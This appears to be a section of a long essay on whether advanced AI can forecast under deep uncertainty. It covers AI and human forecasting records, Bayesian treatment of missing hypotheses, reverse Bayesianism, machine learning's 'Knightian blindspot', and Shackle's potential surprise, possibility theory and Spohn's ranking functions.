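Some of this skill comes from other people's forecasts, as reflected in market prices. ForecastBench gives competitors the current market price for its market questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed more than 420,000 forecasts on settled market questions, using a scale on which always answering 50 per cent earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. ForecastBench's own basic models, which cannot search the news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9.

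Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that the information leading models add to the price did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

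Some entrepreneurs report the opposite from real markets. One told the blogger Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). A system has to beat the market price to do that, but some of the most successful among many gamblers will have won large sums by luck.

Reading market prices well takes skill, but it depends on a crowd that has already studied the question. A superintelligence deciding whether to launch something unfamiliar would often have no such crowd to consult.

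### Longer horizons and less familiar questions

Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts after noticing in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock reported that about five years out, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance, which is the accuracy of someone who gives every listed answer the same probability. Five years was the limit for those experts and questions, not a general one, because some things change so slowly that almost anyone can forecast them for decades. For example, almost anyone can forecast that Switzerland will probably still exist in 2046.

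No AI system has a comparable record, because regular testing began only in 2024. Researchers could in principle test a model on questions whose answers are already known, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, expresses distrust of such tests because information about the answers leaks into them so easily. Training models only on text from before 1913 might reduce that problem, but it would leave them with very little information about the world they were forecasting.

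Newer data on human forecasters extend to about three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Prediction markets provide far more cases. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million settled contracts in twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. It finds that the prices are highly calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70 cents on the dollar happened about 70 per cent of the time. But calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gave every team in an evenly matched league a 0.5 probability of winning its next game would be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts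 would not help a gambler choose bets.

Market prices are also less well calibrated when the result is far off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that they stay too close to 50 per cent. For sports contracts more than a month from settlement, it reports a calibration slope of 1.74, where 1 would be perfect. If that slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, as is usual, teams priced at 70 cents win about 81 per cent of the time. This bias may have little to do with what people can know, since long contracts tie up bettors' money until the result is in, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes.

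Forecasters with a good record can also do badly on a new subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI development and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of the year. A single surprise proves little, because events with a probability of 5 per cent do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a poor model.

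Tournaments also rarely include the kind of question that decisions depend on, such as how a tax cut would change the chance of a recession. Alexander reports that when the Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

### Does a good record justify exact numbers?

Defenders of sharp credences can point to these records. People who state exact probabilities about politics do much better than chance, so the numbers must contain information. *Superforecasting* adds that the best forecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 0.05, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even from much coarser rounding. Defenders can argue that if rounding reduces accuracy, the evidence must have supported something more precise than "fairly likely".

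This is good evidence against very wide credal sets on questions of that kind. It would be perverse for a superforecaster to represent their belief about next month's election as an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. But *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that the record doesn't settle how precise credences should be, especially in unfamiliar domains. Tournaments accept only single numbers, so they don't test whether an interval would have described the forecaster's evidence better. A forecaster whose credence ranged from 0.62 to 0.68 would probably submit a number near 0.65 and do well.

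Under the Brier score, it takes a very long record to detect a small difference in accuracy between forecasters. Suppose events happen 60 per cent of the time, and two forecasters always say 0.60 and 0.61. The second scores worse by 0.0001 on average, but luck shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.01 on each question. The first forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 38,000 independent questions. By the same standard, telling 0.60 from 0.70 takes about 400 questions. With 99 questions, the number in the spring tournament, the forecasts would have to differ by about 0.2.

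A forecaster can sometimes score better by being bolder, but, as with the outbreak of war in 1939, the event alone can't show whether the bolder or the more cautious probability was warranted. Good Judgment notes that its superforecasters gave a 100 per cent probability to a cut in US interest rates in September 2025, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored 0, which is better than the 0.0064 for a forecast of 92 per cent.

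### What a levelling-off would mean

The top AI systems and the top human forecasters now score about the same. If AI systems stopped improving at that level, the simplest explanation would be that the remaining error is due to chance, since nobody can expect an average Brier score better than 0.16 on events with a probability of 0.8. AI systems and people might instead lack the same data, such as the secret plans that partly determine whether India and Pakistan fight. Or they might share a poor model of the world, because AI systems learned from human writing and read the same news and market prices as people.

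Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If a more capable system forecasts better with the same information, the earlier system had a poor model. If extra information improves the forecasts, data were missing. If neither helps, chance becomes a more likely explanation, but there may still be a better theory that nobody has thought of. For example, a plateau in weather forecasting fifty years ago would not have shown that the weather itself prevented better forecasts.

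Alexander describes a way to get further, which the Institute is trying with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point, and compare a forecast with how often each result occurs. They can also change one decision and see what difference it makes. Real events can't be replayed, so a forecaster whose accuracy on elections stops improving could be at the limit of what anyone can know, or well short of it.

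The same doubt applies to Tetlock's five-year limit. His experts might have reached the point beyond which no one can predict better than chance, or a better forecaster with the same evidence might have predicted further ahead. Kay and King would expect the limit to hold for many important questions, but neither they nor their critics can yet cite an AI record long enough to test this.

### Reasoning longer about Knightian questions

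*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) introduces FEH-79, a benchmark built specifically for Knightian uncertainty. Its 79 items are of four kinds: forecasts of one-off events, invented situations without precedent, open-ended dilemmas and strategic situations involving other people's choices. Another 50 items serve as controls. One example of a dilemma is how a hospital should allocate a single ventilator between two patients with the same medical outlook.

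Bogdan predicted that longer reasoning would make answers to such questions worse. In the theory, a reasoner does not know how reliable its own evidence is. It learns something about the world from each further consideration, but it also becomes more committed to a view of its own reliability that may be wrong. Past some point, it should therefore stop and rely on its few best clues.

The experiment used 45 of the items and seven language models, five with downloadable weights and two leading commercial systems. Each model answered each item five times at each of five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, for a total of 7,875 responses. On the Knightian items, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95 per cent credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such loss on control items with definite answers. Bogdan registered the prediction in advance, though the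 experiment departed from the registered plan in some respects.

The result is hard to interpret as evidence about irreducible uncertainty. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer before accuracy can be scored, and the items are supposed to be ones where the evidence does not settle that. The fall in accuracy shows that long reasoning moved the models away from the answers the benchmark favours. Bogdan also represents doubt about reliability with a probability distribution, and says this covers only one tractable kind of Knightian uncertainty.

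The effect also did not grow steadily with capability. It was clear in the stronger downloadable models, pointed the same way but less decisively in the two leading systems, and was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. This could mean that only capable models can reason their way to a wrong answer, but it could also mean that the best models are starting to learn when to stop reasoning.

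## Can an agent assign probabilities to outcomes nobody has thought of?

Forecasters in tournaments answer questions that other people have written, so they don't have to come up with the possible outcomes themselves. In most decisions, the agent has to make its own list of outcomes. If the true outcome is missing from that list, learning from evidence can make the agent more confident without making it less wrong.

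### How Bayes' rule treats a missing hypothesis

Bayes' rule only redistributes credence among the hypotheses an agent already has. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, and one the agent has never thought of doesn't enter the calculation.

Suppose an agent believes that a bag holds either 75 red balls and 25 black ones or the reverse, and gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. In fact the bag holds 60 red and 40 black. The agent draws a ball 100 times, putting it back each time, and gets 60 reds and 40 blacks. Each red triples the odds that the bag is the mostly red one, and each black cuts them to a third, so the odds are now 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent is practically certain of something false, and further draws will only make it more certain. If a ticket costs $70 and pays $100 on red, the agent expects to gain $5, but on average it will lose $10.

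If the agent had given the true mix a prior probability of 0.01, the same hundred draws would have raised that probability to about 0.82. Most of the harm therefore came from leaving the hypothesis out, not from giving it a low prior.

The agent could protect itself by checking whether any hypothesis on its list fits the evidence well. A bag with 75 red balls gives 60 or fewer reds in 100 draws less than once in a thousand tries, so that result would strongly suggest that something is missing from the list. The check doesn't show what is missing, and it needs a run of results. With a one-off event, the agent may not learn that its list was incomplete until the event happens.

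### The invention argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that if human knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Since discoveries change the course of history, he concluded that nobody can predict history scientifically. In *The Black Swan*, the writer Nassim Taleb applied the argument to a Stone Age tribal planner. A good forecast would have to include the wheel, but anyone who can foretell the wheel must "already know what a wheel looks like" and is well on the way to building one. Kay and King put it more strongly: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

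That last version goes too far, because people can have an idea long before anyone makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about 400 years before the Wright brothers flew, and anyone living in between could have given a probability that somebody would build one. The argument is strongest for inventions like the wheel, where having the idea is a large part of inventing them.

*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) objects to an argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. In a video, she said that nobody can specify what machines would have to do to build machines smarter than people, since anyone who could would have built them already. She concluded that there is no rational basis for worrying about such machines. Häggström replies that this reasoning isn't specific to AI, so it would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist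 yet. It would also leave economists' growth forecasts without a rational basis, because they depend on future inventions.

His best example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had thought of the outcome but dismissed it because he knew of no mechanism for it. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs that nobody yet knew how to build.

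People can often give a probability to an invention they can describe only in outline. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025), an essay on law and machine learning, concludes that unplanned innovations rule out perfect prediction, but assigning a probability to an outline doesn't require perfect prediction. The outline gets vaguer the further an outcome is from existing ideas. A Stone Age planner could have wondered whether someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, but not when someone would invent a computer chip.

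### Leaving room for something else

When an agent can't describe an outcome even in outline, a Bayesian can add a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something I haven't thought of". Shackle called this the residual hypothesis and took it as an argument against using probability. The Bayesian instead assigns it a probability, as Tetlock's forecasters did when they left 3 per cent for any unlisted winner in Bolivia.

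The catch-all causes a problem when the agent has to update on evidence. Suppose the agent with the bag had given the catch-all 0.05 and each of its two hypotheses 0.475. To update after 60 reds and 40 blacks, it must know how probable that result would be if the catch-all were true. If it supposes that every mix of colours would then be equally likely, its credence in the catch-all rises from 0.05 to about 0.74. If it supposes that the missing possibilities are bags with 90 balls of one colour, its credence falls below one in a trillion. Either way, the agent is guessing at the contents of the catch-all, which by definition it doesn't know. Once it specifies them, it has an ordinary hypothesis and needs a new catch-all for whatever it still hasn't considered.

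To make a decision, an agent also needs a value for the outcomes it hasn't thought of. Suppose a company expects a product to gain $1 million on average across the outcomes it has listed, and gives a 5 per cent probability to an outcome it hasn't listed. If the unlisted outcomes average zero, the launch has an expected value of $950,000. If they average a loss of $30 million, the expected value is a loss of $550,000. A company that has launched hundreds of products can look up how often things went wrong in ways it hadn't listed and how much that cost, but a company launching the first product of its kind has no such record.

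### Adjusting for black swans

A "black swan", in Taleb's sense, is an event that almost nobody foresees and that has very large effects. Soares accepts that such events happen but thinks a Bayesian can allow for them without describing them. He imagines giving 50 per cent credence to there being a cure for Alzheimer's in 70 years, then asks how a typical black swan would affect that chance. If most would help, he raises his credence, and if most would hinder, he lowers it. If he can't tell, he leaves it at 50 per cent but expects it to move a lot over the coming decades. That gives him a reason to look for new hypotheses and to keep his options open.

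This works better than the catch-all because "there will be a cure" and "there won't" cover every possibility. Events nobody has imagined can change the probability of a cure, but they can't add a third answer. The method still requires someone to estimate how likely such events are and how they would affect the chance of a cure. If Soares gave a probability of 0.4 to a black swan transforming medicine, and put the probability of a cure at 0.7 if that happened and 0.5 if it didn't, his credence in a cure would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. Replacing 0.7 with 0.55 or 0.85 would give 0.52 or 0.64, and it is hard to see how to determine which is right. The adjustment also can't help with outcomes that nobody has asked about, because it starts from a question.

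Soares regards all of this as a problem for limited reasoners, because a Solomonoff reasoner may be surprised but can't overlook a computable hypothesis. No physical machine can be a Solomonoff reasoner, partly because the calculation is too difficult and partly because the machine belongs to the world it is modeling. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that an agent inside its world can't represent every way the world might be, as an agent larger than the world could. Even a fully detailed model of itself would have to be as big as the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with the pursuit of reward. AIXI does reasonably well in any computable world, but only because it is outside that world and has more computing power than anything in it.

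A language model has, in one sense, a complete list of possibilities, because it gives some probability to every possible passage of text, including an accurate description of an invention nobody has thought of. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible passages 200 tokens long. Nobody could search them all for workable inventions, or add up the probabilities of those that describe a new source of energy, so the probabilities are of no use to anyone who doesn't already have the idea.

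### When the list grows

An agent that does think of something new has to fit it in with what it believed before. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, because the agent had no prior for the new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states as

new p(E) / new p(F) = old p(E) / old p(F)

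for any two events E and F that the agent already had in mind. The newcomer takes its share from all of them in proportion.

Suppose a firm assigns a probability of 0.6 to high demand for its product and 0.4 to low demand. It then realises that the government might ban the product, and gives that a probability of 0.25. The probabilities of high and low demand become 0.45 and 0.30, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. Reverse Bayesianism requires that ratio to stay the same, but the firm needs some other basis for the 0.25.

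The result also depends on how the agent described the original possibilities. Suppose it gave 0.5 to a drug that cures Alzheimer's and 0.5 to no cure. It then thinks of replacing damaged brain tissue with artificial parts, and gives that 0.2. The drug and no cure fall to 0.4 each, so the total probability of a cure rises to 0.6. If the agent had started with 0.5 for "a cure of any kind" and 0.5 for no cure, the ratio between them would have to stay at 1 to 1, so thinking of a new treatment could not make a cure more likely.

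New ideas often arrive with new facts. A firm that first thinks of a ban because a minister has called for one also learns something about the minister. *Unforeseen Evidence* separates the growth of the firm's list of possible outcomes from ordinary updating on new facts. Someone who sees only the firm's final beliefs could easily confuse the two.

An agent can also assign a probability to meeting something new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies an agent that samples objects one at a time and can identify each kind only by when it first turned up. Such an agent might use a common statistical rule that treats unseen kinds as if they made up a fixed number of extra observations. Suppose a collector on an unexplored island has caught 60 white butterflies and 30 blue ones, and counts unseen kinds as ten more catches. The next butterfly is then white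 with probability 60/100, blue with probability 30/100 and of a new kind with probability 10/100. If it turns out to be yellow, the probabilities become 60/101 for white, 30/101 for blue, 1/101 for yellow and 10/101 for another new kind. White remains twice as probable as blue, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

The collector can put a usable probability on the next butterfly being a new kind without knowing what that kind will look like or whether it will sting. As the collector catches more butterflies, this probability falls towards zero and the choice of ten matters less. This pattern fits an island with a settled butterfly population, but not technology, where inventions have not become rarer as people have made more of them.

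### Machine learning's blind spot

Much the same problem appears in how engineers train AI. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning researchers largely ignore robustness to "a qualitatively unknown future in an open world". They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

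The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the world the system will act in is the world it trained in. It also gives less weight to later rewards. If each step's reward counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, a catastrophe 1,000 steps away has about 1/23,000 of the weight of an immediate one, so it barely affects what the system learns. Researchers have methods for making systems more robust, but most require someone to specify how the world might vary, and that person may also miss possibilities.

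Lehman and colleagues give the example of a system that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It judges a new kind of mushroom safe because its measurements fall among those of edible ones. An animal might avoid the mushroom because it is unfamiliar. The example is a fair criticism of a network that simply extends the pattern in its data, but not of using probabilities in general. A Bayesian who gave even a 2 per cent credence to an unknown mushroom being deadly would also avoid it.

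Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has no list of future conditions and no theory of risk, yet its products often cope with places their ancestors never saw. In the 1980s, for example, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast water and spread so fast that they clogged water pipes. The researchers credit this robustness to a huge variety of organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. The organisms create unforeseen conditions for one another, and those that can't cope die out over time. Evolution can also revise any part of an organism, including how it learns. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", the usual practice of collecting as many situations as possible and training one system on them.

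The comparison makes evolution look somewhat more successful than it is. Biologists remember the zebra mussel because it succeeded, but most species carried to a new place die out there, and nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which lasted for over 200 million years before better-adapted animals such as early jawed fish drove them into decline. Life as a whole is robust because its lineages vary, so some survive when others die out. A million copies of one AI system lack that variety and may all fail on the same day. Nobody can learn from filtering after a disaster that leaves no survivors, which is why Häggström thinks people can't rely on trial and error with superintelligent AI.

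Diversity can work with smaller losses inside a single organism. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of the immune system, which shuffles pieces of DNA partly at random and so makes cells that can recognise substances neither the body nor its ancestors have met. The body multiplies the cells that turn out to be useful. It prepares for germs nobody has thought of without assigning them probabilities. This works because the body has the resources to make vast numbers of cells that never find a target, and because any germ must have some shape that a cell could fit. An agent preparing for a new political movement or a new weapon doesn't know what range of possibilities to cover.

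Lehman and colleagues do not claim their argument sets a limit on AI. They accept that larger models trained on more data have become remarkably capable, and that models' failures change from one generation to the next. Some failures they cite, such as agents losing their way on long tasks, have since become much less common. They also note that language models' training data includes writing about Knightian uncertainty, including Knight's own work, and that models might learn from it to handle such uncertainty better.

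Researchers have tried to test this ability. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes games whose rules change without warning. A rook might start to move like a bishop, or an agent trained only on chess and its variants might have to play poker after watching five or ten games. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) ran a simpler version with strategies that could not adapt. It tested 30 strategies for a game about cooperation under 20 changes to its payoffs, and 10 poker strategies under 5 changes to the rules. Some strategies held up well, and some changes greatly altered the ranking. In both designs a researcher thought of every change beforehand, so the tests can show how an agent copes with outcomes it has not thought of, but not how it copes with outcomes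 nobody has thought of.

### Novel to whom?

An outcome can therefore be unconceived for one mind and familiar to another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its output is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there is always something harder to predict further ahead, and learnable if studying more of the past output always makes later output easier to predict. A machine that kept designing new aircraft would be open-ended for an engineering student. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which would learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien expert in flight who found nothing new in them.

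An observer watching random static on a television soon learns its probabilities, and the static stops being novel. This is ordinary risk. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, the pictures stay novel, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. An open-ended system lies between the two, because its products surprise the observer when they arrive but make sense afterwards.

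Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended for human observers, and that models trained on a fixed body of data are not, since an observer could eventually learn everything about the data. This argument applies less well now than it did in 2024, because developers no longer train models only on fixed data. If the claim about superhuman AI is right, more capable AI would increase the number of outcomes that people have not thought of. We could infer little from this about how many outcomes the AI itself had missed, because an AI that often surprises its developers may rarely be surprised itself.

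### Does capability close the gap or move it?

The "big world hypothesis", proposed by researchers at the University of Alberta, is a reason to think the AI would keep being surprised. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes it as the idea that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can't represent the best way to act in it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that this is obvious because "the world contains many other agents". He concludes that every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep learning as it moves from one part of the world to another.

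Suppose a superintelligence has a quadrillion bits of memory and shares the world with ten rivals that each have the same amount. Even if it stored nothing else, it could not hold a full copy of its rivals' memories unless they were similar enough to compress into that space. Doubling its memory would help only if its rivals did not double theirs.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this. They treat the agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, like a machine built from cells in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. An agent of any size is limited by that size because the world around it is always larger. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but they measure success by "interactivity", the ability to keep changing one's behaviour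 in ways one can learn to predict. An agent with a narrower aim, such as keeping a room at a steady temperature, might stop learning without doing any worse.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that in natural models of a small agent in a vastly more complex world, extra capacity always brings a substantial improvement. The agent therefore never covers everything.

None of this means that the agent must miss any particular outcome. A world too big to copy may still have a short description that answers the question, just as the traffic model predicts jams without following individual cars. The description may fail if other agents come up with something it leaves out, and how likely that is depends on how capable they are compared with the forecaster.

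Suppose a superintelligence has ideas a hundred times as fast as everyone around it put together. It could work through a year's worth of their ideas in under four days, so it would already have conceived most of their inventions. The invention argument would not stop it from predicting these, because it could make them first. It would still have to guess which of the possible inventions people would pursue. It would have no head start on a rival that thinks as fast as it does, and it could not list the ideas it will have next year without having them now. If many systems became this capable at once, each could foresee far more than people can, but its rivals would also produce far more for it to foresee.

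Studying the natural world doesn't make it produce more new possibilities, so greater capability could let a superintelligence in time think of every kind of particle or chemical reaction that matters for its plans. But it would have no way to test whether its list was complete, because a list with one item missing can fit all the same evidence as a complete one until the missing item turns up.

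## Can uncertainty be represented without probabilities?

An agent that can't tell whether its list of outcomes is complete has no good way to decide how much probability to reserve for the missing ones. Shackle (1970), in *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit*, concluded that probability is the wrong tool for such decisions and proposed asking instead how surprising each outcome would be. Computer scientists later developed a similar idea into a general theory of possibility.

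### Why Shackle gave up probability

Shackle held that a probability gives knowledge about a long series of trials but none about any single trial. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will have an accident this year, but each customer wants to know whether they will have one. Shackle called the insurer's year a divisible experiment, because it consists of many similar cases, and the customer's year a non-divisible one.

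Some decisions can't belong to a series of repeated trials. Shackle called a choice a crucial experiment if making it destroys the conditions that led to it. A firm might spend most of its capital on the first factory to use a new process. If the factory fails, the firm may go bankrupt, and if it succeeds, rivals will copy the process. Either way, the firm can't make the same choice again. Shackle asked what a probability of success could mean when nobody can conceive of repeating the experiment.

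For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so it doesn't require repeated trials. Shackle accepted subjective judgements, and his own measure is subjective. He objected that probabilities divide a fixed total of 1 among the outcomes on a list. People can always think of more outcomes, so they aren't entitled to treat today's list as complete. He described the residual hypothesis, his version of the catch-all, as "an empty box of unknown contents". If people give it too little probability, the probabilities of the listed outcomes must shrink to make room for new ones.

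*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) argues that this shrinking can be dangerous, because a disaster that analysts have already described may end up with a probability low enough for policymakers to ignore. It adds that people usually give a catch-all category too little probability. Someone asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow tends to give a lower figure than the sum of their figures for oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way. Part of that gap is correct, since the sum counts a day twice if two of these things happen. The rest is an error that a better reasoner might avoid.

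### Degrees of potential surprise

Potential surprise is how surprised a person now thinks they would be if an outcome happened. It runs from zero, when the person sees no obstacle to the outcome, to a maximum, when they think it impossible. Derbyshire suggests a scale from 0 to 10.

Any number of rival outcomes can have zero surprise. At least one must, because something has to happen, but if every listed outcome seems surprising, it may be the residual hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. The surprise of "A or B" is the lower of A's and B's. If a fire at the factory rates 6 and a strike rates 2, "a fire or a strike" rates 2, because a strike would be enough to make it true. When an outcome needs two steps, its surprise is that of the more surprising step. If winning a contract rates 3, and delivering on time after winning it rates 5, doing both rates 5.

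A belief takes two grades of disbelief, one for the statement and one for its denial. The grade for the denial is the smallest grade given to any rival outcome. Someone who is sure it will rain gives rain 0 and no rain 10, while someone with no idea gives both 0.

Shackle thought that people facing a crucial choice focus on the most striking gain and the most striking loss. In his view, they don't average the outcomes, because at most one of them will happen. He called an outcome's power to hold attention its "ascendancy", and assumed that it rises with the size of the gain or loss and falls the more surprising the outcome would be. The exact relationship differs from person to person.

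Suppose an investor calculates ascendancy as the sum of money times 1 minus a tenth of the surprise. A project might gain $10 million (surprise 0), $25 million (surprise 4) or $40 million (surprise 8). The ascendancies are 10, 15 and 8, so the focus gain is $25 million. The project might also lose $4 million (surprise 0), $10 million (surprise 3) or $20 million (surprise 7). The ascendancies are 4, 7 and 6, so the focus loss is $10 million. To compare projects, Shackle converted each focus outcome into the unsurprising sum that would hold attention equally well, here a gain of $15 million and a loss of $7 million. The investor then chooses the project with the pair they like best. In Shackle's account, a cautious investor would not risk the whole stake for any gain, while an audacious one would if the gain were large enough.

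Shackle held that if one route to an outcome is perfectly possible, further routes don't make the outcome more possible. This rule ignores information that matters even in a single draw. If an investor thinks winning a lottery with one ticket is perfectly possible, then on this view holding a thousand tickets makes winning no more possible, although the thousand are plainly worth more.

Shackle developed his theory partly by introspection, and Earl (2024), in *G. L. S. Shackle's introspective behavioral economics*, sees in it early versions of later psychological theories of choice. The theory may describe how people with limited attention decide, but a superintelligence that could keep every listed outcome in view would have less reason to reduce them to two.

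There is some evidence that thinking about surprise helps people consider a wider range of outcomes. In a randomised trial that Derbyshire describes, people asked to name surprising values for the factors in a scenario chose more extreme ones than people asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values. The trial did not show that this improved their decisions.

Derbyshire also applies the theory to Britain's response to COVID-19. In early 2020 the government modelled the spread of the virus before imposing a strict quarantine, and the models underestimated how fast it was spreading. By one estimate, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. Derbyshire thinks the government might have acted at once if it had paid attention to the worst case. But a quarantine also had a bad worst case, for the economy, and Shackle gave no method for comparing deaths with lost output. A forecaster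 who gave some probability to much faster spread would also have had a reason to act early.

### Possibility and necessity

Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, name Shackle as the pioneer of possibility theory. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh reached the idea independently in 1978, and Dubois and Prade, who work in Toulouse, developed it further. A possibility measure, written Π, gives each outcome a grade from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome must have a grade of 1. For larger events,

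Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B).

Each possibility measure comes with a necessity measure, N, which grades how certain an event is:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Shackle's surprise scale is the possibility scale reversed, since a possibility of 1 means no surprise and 0 means the greatest surprise. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) treats the necessity of a statement as how surprising it would be to stop believing it.

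Suppose a company is about to build a battery factory and lists three outcomes. It then realises that a rival's new design might make its batteries obsolete. The table compares a Bayesian company, which gives the new outcome a probability of 0.2 and reduces the other probabilities in proportion, with a company that uses possibilities instead.

| Outcome | Probability at first | Probability later | Possibility at first | Possibility later |
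|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate profit | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Small loss | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Large profit | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Batteries become obsolete | not listed | 0.2 | not listed | 0.5 |

The first three possibility grades need not change, because the grades don't have to add up to a fixed total. Necessities can change, however. The necessity of making a profit starts at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. It stays at 0.3 when the company adds obsolescence at 0.5, but would have fallen to 0.1 if the company had graded obsolescence at 0.9.

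This limits what Shackle's approach can do about the residual hypothesis. If the company gives "something we haven't thought of" a possibility of 1, every event made up of listed outcomes has a necessity of 0, so the company can't be even slightly certain of a profit. To be certain to any degree, it must grade the residual below 1, and it has no better basis for that grade than a Bayesian has for the probability of a catch-all. The approach's remaining advantage is that adding new outcomes doesn't lower the grades of old ones, as it can with probabilities.

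### Learning from evidence

Possibilities change with evidence much as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. The company multiplies each outcome's grade by how possible the evidence would be given that outcome. It then divides each product by the largest one, whereas a Bayesian would divide by their sum.

Suppose a big customer cancels an order. The company gives the cancellation a possibility of 0.2 if it is heading for a moderate profit, 0.1 if for a large one, and 1 for the other two outcomes. Multiplying these by the outcomes' earlier possibilities gives 0.2 for moderate profit, 0.7 for small loss, 0.03 for large profit and 0.5 for obsolescence. Dividing each by the largest, 0.7, gives about 0.29, 1, 0.04 and 0.71, so the company now finds a small loss entirely unsurprising.

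Multiplying the grades makes sense only if their numerical values are meaningful. If the company can only rank outcomes by how possible they are, Dubois and Prade replace the product with the smaller of the two grades. They then raise the highest result to 1 and leave the others unchanged, which gives the four outcomes grades of 0.2, 1, 0.1 and 0.5. Under this rule, weak evidence never accumulates. If ten more customers independently cancel, and each cancellation has a possibility of 0.2 given a moderate profit, the smallest grade is still 0.2. A reasoner with a huge amount of weak evidence would waste most of it.

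### Ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised a system in which evidence does accumulate. In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (2013), he wanted to represent plain belief, as when someone believes that a shop is open but would change their mind on seeing it shut. A high probability doesn't quite capture this, because people who believe A and believe B normally believe both together. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the probability that they all lose is zero.

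Spohn gives each outcome a rank, which is a whole number that measures disbelief. At least one outcome has rank 0, and an event has the lowest rank of any outcome in it. A person believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. The rank of one event given another is

rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A).

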